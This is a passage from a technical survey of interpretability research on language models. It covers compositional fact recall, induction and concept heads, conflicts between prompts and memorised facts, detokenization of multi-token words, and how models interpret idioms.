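Here h is the vector at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, and e is the original model's vector for the new country's name at the same layer. With this term and another that keeps similar facts unchanged, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 54% for the unmodified model on the same chains with the original facts. Replacing e with the country's output embedding gave 22% to 23% across the three models, and replacing it with the input embedding gave 25% to 27%.

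The method also helped on the questions Balesni and colleagues designed, which combine fictional people with real second facts. Llama 3 8B scored 17% with ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with the method. It scored 67% when the question named the real item directly. Balesni and colleagues had also tried to train the bridge vector, but their attempts failed, possibly because they used the input and output embeddings as targets.

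In Shi's experiments, models given ordinary fine-tuning answered correctly 81% to 89% of the time when the new fact came last in the chain. These results don't necessarily contradict the prediction that a new fact can't serve as the second hop, because the correct answer is the same word that fine-tuning had just trained the models to say. The fine-tuned models also lost more than half of their correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, so some of the successes may have come from a general tendency to give the new answer.

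The two explanations apply to different failures. When the second fact is old, as in most of Shi's experiments, the model can already look it up using an intermediate vector, and correcting the bridge restores much of the model's accuracy. When the second fact is also new, the later layers may have nothing to look up, even with a corrected bridge.

### Following definitions in a prompt

A model can compose material it has never seen if its weights contain a general method for following definitions. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced such a method in a small transformer with four layers. Each prompt defines some letters as colours and gives examples of functions that rearrange them. For example:

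- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink

The second line shows that the function S gives the colour of the letter on its right, then the colour of the letter on its left, then the colour of the letter on its right again. So the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". The model got 94% of new combinations right. It can't have stored the answers, because the meanings of the letters change from one prompt to the next.

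Tang and colleagues divide the computation into three steps. In the first, attention heads trace each colour in the example to its source. Pink belongs to D, which is in position 3 of "B S D", and blue belongs to B, in position 1. One head finds the position of the letter and another finds the position of S, and the model compares the two to get the letter's place in the expression. The example becomes the pattern 3, 1, 3, which doesn't include the specific colours.

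The second step attaches the positions in the question to new colours. In "A S B", A is in position 1 and B is in position 3. One head passes these positions to the definitions of A and B, and another passes them to the colours, so red carries a 1 and blue carries a 3. In the last step, one head reads the pattern one number at a time, and another finds the colour with the matching number. The pattern 3, 1, 3 then gives blue, red, blue.

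To check that the model uses these positions, the researchers swapped the positions of the two letters at the first head that carries them. The last head's attention moved from the correct colour to the other one, and the scores also shifted toward the other colour. Accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, partly because other heads do similar work. Shuffling the positions at random did not produce the same shift.

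The intermediate values here are positions, not words or entities, but they meet the three tests. They can be read from the vectors, changing them changes the answer in the predicted direction, and the same heads can use them with any colours and any function of this kind. Probes could not identify which function a prompt had defined, so the model seems to apply the rearrangement without representing "S" separately, unlike when it looks up a stored operation such as "opposite".

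The circuit works only for a narrow kind of prompt. When the function moved from the middle to the front, as in "S A B", the model's accuracy fell to chance. A second model, with six layers and functions of up to five letters, developed a similar circuit, but nobody has yet shown that large language models use the same one. When the question comes at the end of the prompt, most large models could not follow exactly the same steps, because the small model passes positions from the question to the definitions, and in most language models a definition can't draw on words that come after it. These models would have to bring the relevant definitions forward to the question instead.

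## Copying from the prompt, and prompts that contradict memory

Copying from the prompt is simpler than following definitions in it. If a story introduces a character called "Zor Quell" and later mentions "Zor", a language model usually predicts "Quell" next. Training can't have linked two invented words, so the link must come from the prompt. Copying is harder to interpret when the prompt contradicts something the model has learned, because the stored fact and the prompt then favor different words at the same position.

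### How an induction head works

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that complete a sequence "A B … A" with B. Suppose A is the single token "Zor" and B is the single token "Quell". The first head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "Quell" records that the previous token was "Zor". The second head, called the *induction head*, is in a later layer. When the model reaches the second "Zor", this head uses that record to find "Quell" and raises the score of "Quell" as the next token.

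The search depends on how a head sets its attention weights. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head at position i gives each position j a match score,

s(i,j) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j)

and softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. After the first head has run, the vector at "Quell" is roughly e(Quell) + p(Zor), where e(Quell) represents the token itself and p(Zor) is the mark. In an induction head, W_QK produces a high score when e(w) at the current position meets p(w), for the same word w, at an earlier one. If the matching position scores 5 and nine others score 0, "Quell" gets about 94% of the attention. The head then copies e(Quell) to the current position, where the output matrix turns it into a high score for that word.

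The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this arrangement K-composition, because the first head's output feeds into the key, the side of the match that comes from the earlier position. This is compositional computation, with the mark as the intermediate value. The weights store only the procedure, which works for any A and B, and the link from "Zor" to "Quell" exists only in the prompt. Olsson's group had found such heads in models with two attention layers and no MLP layers, but not in models with one layer, where no earlier head can supply the mark.

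Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens instead of identical ones, account for most *in-context learning*. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as this measure improved sharply. Removing the heads from small models made in-context learning much worse. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and they rated its strength as medium.

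Later experiments have examined parts of this claim under tighter control. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) followed a two-layer model through training. Between steps 120 and 200, heads in the first layer began attending to the previous token, heads in the second began doing induction, and the model's loss dropped. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a minimal task the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the prompt's length.

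*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero in three language models. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Ordinary models seem to spread copying over many heads, since *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in models with 1.7 billion weights, compared with 4 in models that have a separate component for copying.

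### Copying tokens and copying meanings

An induction head that copies one token at a time can't translate. The French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes", for example, split into different numbers of tokens, so they can't be matched token by token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for a second kind of head, one that copies whole words by meaning, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

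The researchers used words that split into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and the first token, "w". The researchers recorded each head's output at the last random token before the second "w". They inserted that output at the same position in a second prompt, where "waxwing" had not appeared, and measured whether the model became more likely to predict "ax" after "w". At that position the model is predicting "w", so a head that also makes "ax" more likely one token later is probably carrying information about the whole word. To find heads that copy single tokens, they replaced "waxwing" with random tokens and measured the effect on the prediction of the next token.

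The rankings of heads by word copying and by token copying had little overlap, and the scores were uncorrelated. The researchers call the heads that copy words concept induction heads. These were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, while token induction heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. When a model was about to copy "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads attended to "ane", where the model has processed the whole word.

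Feucht and colleagues then separately replaced the outputs of the top concept heads and the top token heads with their average values. Each test prompt listed ten words and then began a second list, which repeated the words, translated them, or gave their synonyms or opposites. Without concept heads, Llama 2 7B got worse at translations, synonyms and opposites but could still copy. Without token heads, it could no longer copy random tokens but could still do the other tasks. It could copy a list of English words in both cases, presumably because each set of heads can do this alone. Results were similar for Llama 3 and OLMo 2, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia.

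Removing token heads stops a model from copying random tokens, which is not very surprising because the researchers had selected the heads with a similar task. The errors on ordinary text are more informative, since the models kept the meaning but lost the exact wording. With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 7B copied a literary sentence in slightly different words, dropping "not without pleasure" and changing "in many cases" to "many times". Llama 3 8B rewrote a loop in a piece of Python code as an equivalent one-line expression.

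The output of the concept heads can also be reused in a different prompt. When Feucht and colleagues moved it from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian into one that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese, Llama 2 7B gave the Chinese for "child". The swap worked best with about 80 heads. Another group, *function vector heads*, carries information about the task. Moving their output from a French-to-English prompt to a German-to-Russian one made the model answer in English without changing which word it translated. Swapping the output of selected heads therefore separates the word from the target language more cleanly than the whole-vector swaps by Khandelwal and Pavlick.

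Concept induction therefore combines the prompt, which determines which word comes next, with knowledge that only the weights can supply, such as the fact that "w", "ax" and "wing" together name a bird, or the Chinese word for "child". A follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), adds the weight matrices of the top concept heads and uses the sum to extract a word's meaning from a vector. Doing the same with the token heads' matrices extracts the word's written form.

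Meaning may also help heads decide where to copy from. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) used 16 heads to choose which earlier occurrence of a word in a novel to copy from. Rules based only on the text, such as picking the longest matching run of tokens, achieved 53% to 60% of the heads' improvement in prediction. When the heads chose differently and were right, the passage they chose usually shared no preceding token with the current one.

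### The comparison with two routes of reading

Feucht and colleagues take the name "dual-route" from research on reading. Psychologists describe a sublexical route, which converts letters into speech sounds, and a lexical route, which goes straight from a written word to its meaning. Evidence for two routes comes partly from people with brain injuries. In 1966, Marshall and Newcombe described a patient who read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could grasp some of a word's meaning but could not read its letters, a condition called deep dyslexia. In Feucht and colleagues' analogy, tokens correspond to letters, and removing token heads corresponds to damaging the sublexical route.

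The effects of damage support this comparison. Each set of heads can fail while the other keeps working. Copying nonsense depends on one set, but familiar words can go through either. After corresponding damage, both the patient and the model make errors related in meaning to the right answer.

The routes themselves have less in common. A reader who sounds out an unfamiliar word uses general rules to turn spelling into sound, while a token head only copies a token from earlier in the prompt. Tokens are also a poor match for letters because many common words are a single token. For those words, Feucht and colleagues found the same pattern of damage but a weaker separation, and they suggest that token heads may help with tasks that depend on meaning in these cases. The errors also differ, since the patient's changed what the word referred to, while the models mostly produced paraphrases.

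The two kinds of head also partly overlap. One head in Llama 2 7B ranked third for copying tokens but also attended strongly to the ends of words, and some concept heads in OLMo 2 were good at copying single tokens earlier in training. The experiments are evidence that these models copy in two ways, but not that they read as people do.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

An induction head copies a false statement as readily as a true one. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They tested 62,992 combinations of country and city on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The models were more likely to answer with the capital they had learned, here Warsaw, if the country appeared often in the training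 text, and less likely to repeat the false capital if that city appeared often. Larger models relied more on memory.

The researchers then looked for heads that favour either answer by comparing how much each head's output raised the two cities' scores. In Pythia 1.4B, they found a "memory head" that favours Warsaw and an "in-context head" that favours London. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86% and cut the share that came from memory from 43% to 4%. Strengthening that output raised the share from memory only to 50%.

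A negative multiplier makes the head push against the answers it would normally support. Like the swap of Texas for California, the experiment therefore doesn't show how much the head contributes in an ordinary run. The head seems to handle places rather than stored facts in general. Its weights mostly promote words related to geography, and when Yu and colleagues applied the same change to CounterFact, a dataset of facts on many subjects, answers from memory and from the prompt both became less common, while invalid answers became more common.

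Heads can also favour a stored fact without retrieving it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights, followed the false statement 96% of the time. For each component, they calculated how much it favours the false answer at the last position:

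Δ = (score added to "Google") − (score added to "Apple")

The values were almost always larger for attention layers than for MLP layers, and they were close to zero in the first five of the model's twelve layers. Two heads in the last two layers made up about 70% of the total contribution to the true answer. They attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and bringing back "Apple". Multiplying their attention to "Google" by 5 raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. The model gives the stored fact in these cases largely because the heads suppress the copied word, which leaves "Apple" with the highest score.

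### How far the conflict results generalise

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments and confirmed the main results for both models after correcting a problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model could recall, but GPT-2 small gave the right answer to only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts when they were given without a contradicting statement.

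Rewording the prompt had about as much effect as strengthening the two heads. With the corrected data, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 5% of cases, and in 46% after the researchers strengthened the heads. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), without strengthening the heads, raised the share to 50%. The original prompts make copying likely because the second sentence repeats the first sentence word for word up to the answer.

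Over half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many of the product names include the maker's name, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can answer "Microsoft" by copying it from the product name, so some apparent recall may be another form of copying. In most other domains, the false answer still ranked above the true one most of the time after the researchers strengthened the two heads.

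In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found no small set of heads with comparable control. Switching off the head that most favoured the false answer, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The logit lens may have missed the important heads, or the model may spread the work over more heads. Different heads may also handle different subjects. If so, changing the same heads for every prompt would have little effect overall. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports this kind of specialisation and finds it stronger in larger models.

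The behaviour itself is also less regular than it first appeared. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the test with capital cities on 31 models with up to 32 billion weights, and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models did rely more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers. This is partly because small models often have no stored fact that contradicts the prompt. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, for example, could not name the author of any book in the test. The effect of a country's frequency appeared in 17 of the 31 models but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B.

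Small changes to the prompt could switch a model between answering from memory and following the prompt. In the most extreme case, rephrasing the question changed a model's share of memorised answers by at least 80 percentage points. Inserting roughly 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B. The same text lowered that share in some Qwen3 and Ministral models, by up to 28 points in Qwen3 and 39 points in Ministral. Further training after the main training made Qwen3 models rely less on memory on average, but made the Instruct versions of Ministral rely on it more.

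Studies more consistently find that models tend to follow a false claim when a fluent passage supports it. Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens increased reliance on the prompt in all 31 models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single source at least 94% of the time, whether their certainty about the stored fact was low or high. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicts between the prompt and memory have little effect on tasks that require almost no stored knowledge, but substantially reduce performance on tasks that depend on it.

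These swings make it unlikely that a model gives its memory a fixed weight relative to the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that a head can switch from favouring the prompt to favouring memory when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Labels such as "memory head" may therefore describe a head's role in one set of prompts better than its behaviour in general.

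### What MLP layers learn first

Transformers are often summarized as storing memories in MLP layers and handling the prompt in attention layers. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) tested a version of this claim in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. They define a distributional association as a prediction that depends only on the last token, such as "the" after "to", and in-context reasoning as any prediction that depends on several tokens. Recalling that Madrid is in Spain therefore counts as in-context reasoning, because the model has to combine the subject with the relation. This makes their "association" much narrower than a stored association in general.

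In the toy task, each sequence of characters has its own correct answer, which the model must find in the sequence. One character acts as a trigger. The character after each trigger is the correct answer half the time and a noise token the other half. The noise token is the same in every sequence. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model predicts what follows. The model can learn "trigger, then noise" as a fixed pair, but it needs an induction head to find the correct answer.

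A trained two-layer transformer predicted the noise token about half the time, in line with its training data. When the researchers removed the second MLP layer, the model gave the correct answer with a probability of about 0.98. That layer had stored the fixed pairing of the trigger with the noise token, while the second attention layer attended to the correct answers after earlier triggers rather than to the noise. The model learned the fixed pairing before it learned to use attention this way.

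Chen and colleagues explain the order with a simplified one-layer model. They calculate how strongly each part favours the noise token after a single step of training. With a large training sample, the results are approximately

MLP: η_f · α  attention: (η_v / N) · α

where α is the share of noise, N is the number of ordinary tokens, and η_f and η_v are the step sizes for the two parts. With equal steps and the 65 characters of the toy task, the signal for attention would be 65 times weaker. The MLP reads the trigger directly, while attention at first averages over the whole sequence, so most of what it reads is irrelevant. Once the MLP accounts for the noise, training pushes attention towards the correct answers.

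To look for the same division in real models, they used a method that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. Any weight matrix is a sum of outer products, which one can order by size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia 1B assigned a probability of 0.50 to "the" and 0.08 to "Spain". After the researchers trimmed its MLP weights, keeping only the largest terms, the probability of "the" fell to 0.03 and that of "Spain" rose to 0.30. Trimming also made "Mary" more likely relative to "the" after "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". During training, Pythia had learned to predict "the" in such sentences within about 10 steps, but took around 2,000 to start favouring the right name.

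In these examples, trimming mainly removed the model's tendency to follow "in" with "the". The examples don't show that trimming gives a model better access to the facts. "The" is a good continuation, and the untrimmed model went on to write "the north of Spain". It also predicted "Spain" directly when the prompt ended in "the country of".

The benefit was smaller and less consistent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solved by writing out their steps. With one worked example in the prompt, trimming raised the score of Phi-3, a Microsoft model, from 56.0% to 66.1%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 46.1%. With eight examples, trimming lowered Phi-3's score from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama's from 56.0% to 53.8%. This suggests that MLP layers do more than interfere with using the prompt, since otherwise trimming should still have helped with eight examples.

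### Does the division of labour hold?

Only attention can bring "London" from an earlier sentence to the position where the model answers, so this half of the usual summary follows from the transformer's design. The other half, that MLP layers store memories, is much less secure. Trimming MLP weights made "Spain" more likely, so the parts that Chen and colleagues removed can't have been essential for that fact. When they trained a version of their toy model without MLP layers, attention learned the fixed pair and stored it in a small, separable part of its weights. MLP layers seem to learn such pairs because they can do so fastest, but attention can store them when there are no MLP layers.

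Some attention heads in ordinary models store associations too, including the antonym heads and some that Geva and colleagues studied. A single head can also help both to recall facts from memory and to copy from the prompt. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads in GPT-2 small that carry a country's name to the last position when the model recalls that country's capital. One of them, head 0 in layer 10, can't map countries to capitals itself and is also active in tasks that rely only on the prompt. Ortu and colleagues list a head with the same number among the four that most strongly promote the copied word.

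Some evidence supports the usual division between attention and MLP layers during conflicts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who attribute failures to follow the prompt partly to copying heads that lose track of it and partly to MLP layers that overwrite it with stored knowledge. But the division isn't consistent in GPT-2 small. Dotsinski and colleagues found that some MLP layers favoured the prompt's false answer by up to 0.7 points, about half the largest value for an attention layer. Ortu and colleagues found that the last attention layer favoured the stored fact by about 0.8.

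## Multi-token words and idioms

A model has to treat "window", "p" and "ane" as one word before it can copy "windowpane" by its meaning. The pieces of a word often have nothing to do with the meaning of the whole. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and it uses two tokens for "Hawaii" but four for "hawaii". The model can't work out what "northeastern" means from "he" and "astern", so it must have learned what the whole sequence stands for. Idioms such as "kick the bucket" raise the same problem with whole words. But "kick the bucket" can also be literal, so the stored meaning competes with one that the model can compose from the words.

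### How tokens become words

Researchers call the joining of tokens into words *detokenization*. It happens at the word's last token, because that is the first position with access to all the tokens in the word.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that the vector at the last token of a multi-token word or name loses information about the individual tokens. They trained linear probes to predict, from the vector at one position, the token there and the tokens just before it. At the end of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. It did not fall this way at other positions, including the earlier tokens of the same name. Words split into several tokens showed the same pattern.

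The researchers then used this erasure to search for other sequences that the models treat as units. For a two-token sequence, their score is

ψ = (D_in − D_out) / 5

D_in adds up how much harder it becomes, between layers 1 and 9, to read the last two tokens of the sequence from the last position. D_out adds up the same change for three readings of tokens outside the sequence, and 5 is the total number of readings. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the search recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B. Of these, 45% were multi-token words or names, but the search found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names, and others were phrases such as "thank you for your understanding".

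Erasure is indirect evidence, because it doesn't show what replaces the information about the pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of the whole word. They split words that normally take one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. At layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, the closest embedding was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. When a typo caused the split, the model still matched about 40% of the words to the correct spelling.

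Words that always take several tokens have no embedding of their own, so Kaplan and colleagues used a Patchscope to prompt the model to repeat the word from a single hidden vector. Given a vector from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B reproduced the whole word 64% of the time. For 23% of words, the model could not reproduce the word from any layer's vector. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", though the Patchscope may have failed to decode some of them.

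Kaplan and colleagues also added the assembled vectors to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. They trained a small adjustment to these entries and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model could then read and write these words as single tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, and it needed 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens to process the same texts. This is good evidence that later layers can reuse an assembled word much as they use any other.

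### What attention and MLP layers contribute

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first combines a word's tokens at the last token and that MLP layers then retrieve the whole word. In Llama 2 7B, the second token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first in the early layers and only weakly afterward. To test the role of the MLP layers, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that decoded to the whole word under the logit lens. The share of words they could decode from the last token fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs had little effect.

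This drop is partly an artifact of the method, which uses the lens both to choose what to remove and to measure the result. A second test avoids this problem by measuring whether the model can name a country's capital. When the researchers split country names, the model still named the capital 88% of the time. Removing the MLP outputs that carried the country's name cut this to 41%, while removing random outputs cut it to 74%. The model therefore uses the assembled name to find the capital.

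Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two contributions with pairs of split words that share a piece. After "po" and "or", Llama 2 7B's vector near the end of the network closely resembles its usual vector for "poor", with a cosine similarity of 0.91. After "err" and "or", the similarity to "error" is only 0.48. The last piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from what attention brings from the first. Copying the attention output of layer 1 from successful runs into failed ones closed 53% of the gap between them, raising the average similarity to the successful word from about 0.43 to 0.71. (Layer 1 is the second layer, since the numbering starts at 0.)

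Other pairs shared their first piece, as with "folder" and "food". For these, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to carry a signal about the earlier piece, which the MLP combines with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found both stages in twelve models. Models with rotary position encoding, which makes the distance between tokens directly available to attention, needed 1 to 5 layers, while those that learn a separate vector for each position needed 5 to 10.

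Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP does not look words up as separate entries. When they gradually scaled its output from zero to normal strength, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. But they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. Adding more and more of a retrieved vector would also produce a smooth rise, so this experiment can't exclude a lookup. Gradually varying the MLP's input would be a better test. They also studied only artificially split words, and ordinary multi-token words might work differently.

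Attention weights also store some knowledge of which pieces belong together. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses only the weights of GPT-2's first layer to split its attention scores into parts that depend on the tokens and parts that depend on their positions. For the token "iens", the token part in two heads gives its highest score to an earlier "sap", as in "sapiens". For "Jackson", the token part in one of these heads gives high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The position parts give higher scores to nearby tokens, so the token and position parts together direct attention to related pieces nearby.

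The model therefore stores a multi-token word as an association, but has to assemble the key to it. The way the text is split can prevent the model from assembling that key. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B continued it much as it would the intact word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

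### Completing an idiom and knowing what it means

Idioms are also useful for testing a model's memory for wording. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, collected 814 English idioms whose last word is hard to guess without knowing the phrase, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". They excluded phrases shorter than four words and those whose ending several models could predict from only part of the phrase. GPT-2 large, one of the four models they tested, completed 48% of the idioms.

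When a model completed an idiom correctly, the last word rose to the top of the logit-lens ranking in the lower layers, but its probability stayed low until the upper layers, where it climbed steeply. This two-phase pattern was less distinct for ordinary text and for idioms that the model failed to complete. Zeroing MLP neurons in the early layers of GPT-2 medium often changed the completion, but zeroing them in the upper layers rarely did. Haviv and colleagues concluded that the model retrieves the phrase in its early layers.

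A model can complete an idiom without being able to identify its meaning, and the reverse may also be true. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities in six languages. GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 96% of the sampled English idioms it could complete and 90% of those it could not. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 93% and 78%. Having memorized the wording evidently helps a model identify the meaning, but both models did well without it.

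One explanation is that models work out the meanings of some idioms from their words. "Every cloud has a silver lining" is easier to work out this way than "kick the bucket". Kim and colleagues favour a mixture of memory and such reasoning, but a model may also recognise an idiom that it can't reproduce, as people often do. A multiple-choice test doesn't distinguish these explanations. *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026) suggests measuring how the model's representation of the whole sentence changes when one word of the idiom changes. If each word contributes to the figurative meaning, the changes should be systematic.

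### Two readings of "kick the bucket"

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces both readings of 245 English idioms inside Llama 3.2 1B. It repeats the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 7 billion weights. In an earlier psychology study, people had rated each idiom's literal meaning as plausible.

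The test sentences stop just before a word that would reveal the reading, as in "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the man dies, "old" or "sick" would make sense, whereas "angry" or "mad" would suit a man who kicks a container. To find such words for every idiom, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). They compared the scores that the larger model gave to possible next words after each paraphrase. The 20 words with the largest difference in favour of the figurative version became the set C_f, and the 20 at the other extreme became C_l. For any sentence s, the two readings then have the scores

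F(s) = Σ p(c | s), summed over the words c in C_f

L(s) = Σ p(c | s), summed over the words c in C_l

If "old" has a probability of 0.3, "sick" 0.2 and "angry" 0.1, and the other listed words have none, F is 0.5 and L is 0.1.

The researchers replaced one layer's attention output at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences. In layer 1, this lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Removing the early MLP outputs also favoured the literal reading, but removing attention or MLP outputs from layer 4 onwards had almost no effect. The same changes in layer 1 did much less damage to the paraphrases, but removing the MLP output in layer 0 disrupted all three kinds of sentence.

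Oh and colleagues interpret the rise in the literal score as evidence that the early layers suppress the literal reading. They may be right, but the scores are sums of probabilities over competing words, so if "old" and "sick" become less probable, other words become more probable even if nothing was suppressing them.

They also tested whether these components could produce a figurative reading in a sentence that lacked one. They identified the 20 attention heads with the strongest effect on both scores, 18 of them in the first four layers. They copied the outputs of these heads and the early MLP layers from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase. The figurative score rose by 0.17 on average and the literal score fell by 0.29, but the effects varied greatly between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58. Copying from random components changed each score by less than 0.01.

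The model therefore represents the figurative meaning and uses it to choose the next word. In the copying experiment, this meaning also carried over to another sentence, but that sentence had the same form and needed the same kind of continuation. A stronger test of reuse would be to ask the model for the opposite of "kick the bucket" and check whether the same representation of dying leads to "live".

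### Two pathways to the next word

After the idiom, the figurative and literal readings seem to reach the final prediction by partly different routes. Oh and colleagues compared the model's vectors with separate embeddings of a figurative and a literal paraphrase. At "because", the first word after the idiom, the vectors became more similar to the figurative paraphrase than to the literal one after layer 4. At the end of the sentence, they were still comparably similar to both.

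To test the routes, the researchers inserted activations from each paraphrase at "because". In a second experiment, they changed the activations at the idiom but restored the original ones at "because", so any effect had to bypass that word. The table gives the largest change in each score at any layer.

| Route tested | Reading inserted | Change in figurative score | Change in literal score |
|---|---|---|---|
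| Through "because" | Figurative | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Through "because" | Literal | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Bypassing "because" | Figurative | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Bypassing "because" | Literal | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the path through "because" favours the figurative reading and that the direct path favours the literal one. The second claim has better support. On the direct path, inserting the figurative reading lowered the literal score by 0.25, while inserting the literal reading lowered the figurative score by only 0.10. At "because", the corresponding drops were almost equal, at 0.09 and 0.10. The "direct" path also isn't entirely direct, because information could pass through "he" and "was" before reaching the last word.

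### What an earlier sentence changes

The researchers then added a sentence before the idiom to indicate the intended reading. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests dying, and "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests kicking. They kept only the cases where this context shifted the model's predictions toward the intended reading, so the results cover only successful disambiguation.

After a figurative context, removing early MLP outputs lowered the figurative score by up to 0.62. After a literal context, removing the MLP output of layer 1 still lowered it by up to 0.33, so the model must retrieve some of the figurative meaning even when the previous sentence makes it inappropriate. Removing attention in layers 3 to 7 after a literal context raised the figurative score and lowered the literal one. Attention in these layers therefore seems to help correct the first retrieval.

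Oh and colleagues checked this by making the idiom's tokens attend to the wrong context while keeping their original queries. Replacing a figurative context with a literal one affected the prediction from layer 0, while replacing a literal context with a figurative one mattered mainly in layers 2 to 6. Context can therefore influence the interpretation from the first layer, but overriding a familiar figurative meaning appears to take several more layers.

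### A second search for idiom circuits

In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, independently of Oh and colleagues and with a different method. Gomes compared sentences such as "That was a piece of cake" with a plain statement of the meaning, "That was easy", and with altered versions such as "That was a slice of cake". By layer 4, the vector at the end of the idiom had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to the vector for "That was easy", while the altered versions stayed below about 0.45.

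The next step was *path patching*, which replaces individual connections between components instead of a component's whole output. For each connection between words, Gomes substituted the activation from an altered sentence and measured

d = cos θ(before) − cos θ(after)

where θ is the angle between the idiom's vector and the vector for its meaning. If d was larger than a small threshold in either direction, the connection stayed in the circuit. Gomes repeated this with several altered sentences and merged the results into one circuit for each of eight idioms.

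The same few attention heads appeared in many of the circuits. Head 0 in layer 2 had a clear effect on six of the eight idioms, with the largest d (0.20) for "kicked the bucket". Nearly all the important exchange between words happened in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Most of this processing occurred at the last word of the idiom.

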